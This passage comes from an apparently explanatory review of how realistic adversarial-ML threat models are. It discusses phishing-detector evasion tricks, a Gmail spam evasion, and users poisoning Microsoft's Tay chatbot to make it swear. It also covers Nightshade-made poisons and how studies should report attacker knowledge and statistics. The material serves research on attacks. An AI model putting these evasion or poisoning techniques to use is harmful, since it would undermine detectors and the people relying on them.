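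The tricks on these pages were simple. On 25 pages the attackers had changed the style of the company's name, on 23 they had blurred the logo, and on 20 they had cropped parts of the image. None of this requires computing gradients. However, the sample included only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would have missed any page where an attacker had used gradients to make the detector confident that the page was safe.

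In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues also searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. "Evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In the slides for their talk, they acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

Later work draws on this argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that detect network intrusions, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues to support the claim that real cases are lacking. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from a public list kept by the research organization MITRE. It argues that some would not achieve a realistic attacker's goals and that ordinary security measures could largely prevent others.

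Computing time can be a misleading measure of the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a contest in which teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning entry used 320 queries but took two people 42 days. The third-placed contestant, working alone, finished in 12 days with 608 queries. A poisoner likewise has to find out how the victim collects data and get the poisons into that data, and GPU-hours don't measure that work.

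Documented cases suggest that attackers can exploit a system after learning how it behaves, without knowing the details of its model. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical attachments. The spammer added an invisible attachment full of reputable web domains. This was evasion, but it resembles the early poisoning attack on SpamBayes, in which the attacker fills spam with ordinary words.

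Twitter users needed even less knowledge to poison Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. To teach it to swear, they only had to know that it picked up language from the people who talked to it. Grosse and colleagues also mention poisoning cases reported in an earlier survey of practitioners.

Such cases don't show that optimized poisoning is rare, because a successful clean-label attack on a single target might go unnoticed. Artists already post optimized poisons made with Nightshade, which does the calculations for them. Once someone releases such a tool, others can make optimized poisons without understanding gradients.

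### What a study should report

A study should describe what the attacker knows about each part of the system. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend replacing "white-box" and "black-box" with perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component, including the steps that collect and prepare data. Bitton and colleagues distinguish more finely between attackers who know the exact model, those who know the algorithm and its settings, and those who know only the algorithm. They also list the attacker's access separately from the attacker's knowledge.

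A study might state, for example, that the attacker has the public checkpoint and a tenth of the clean images, knows the optimizer but not the augmentation, and can add 50 images but not choose their labels. Readers could then judge which assumptions fit their own system.

The victims should include models with architectures and training recipes that the researchers did not use to develop the attack. Changing one condition at a time shows which wrong guess matters, and changing several together shows whether the attack still works under a more realistic mix of errors. Failed attacks are also worth reporting. Apruzzese and colleagues praise a website fingerprinting study that began with attackers who did not know the system existed, even though those attackers failed, because such attacks are more likely in practice.

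Researchers should train several victims with different seeds for each target, but shouldn't treat all the runs as independent. Geiping and colleagues report a standard error of 12.3 percentage points for the attacker who ignored the victim's augmentation, based on ten targets with eight models each. Eighty independent runs would have given a standard error of only 5.2 points, so treating the runs as independent would make the result look much more precise than it is.

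Researchers should report results for each target as well as the average. They should also report how often clean models already give the attacker's label, because otherwise ordinary mistakes can count as successful attacks.
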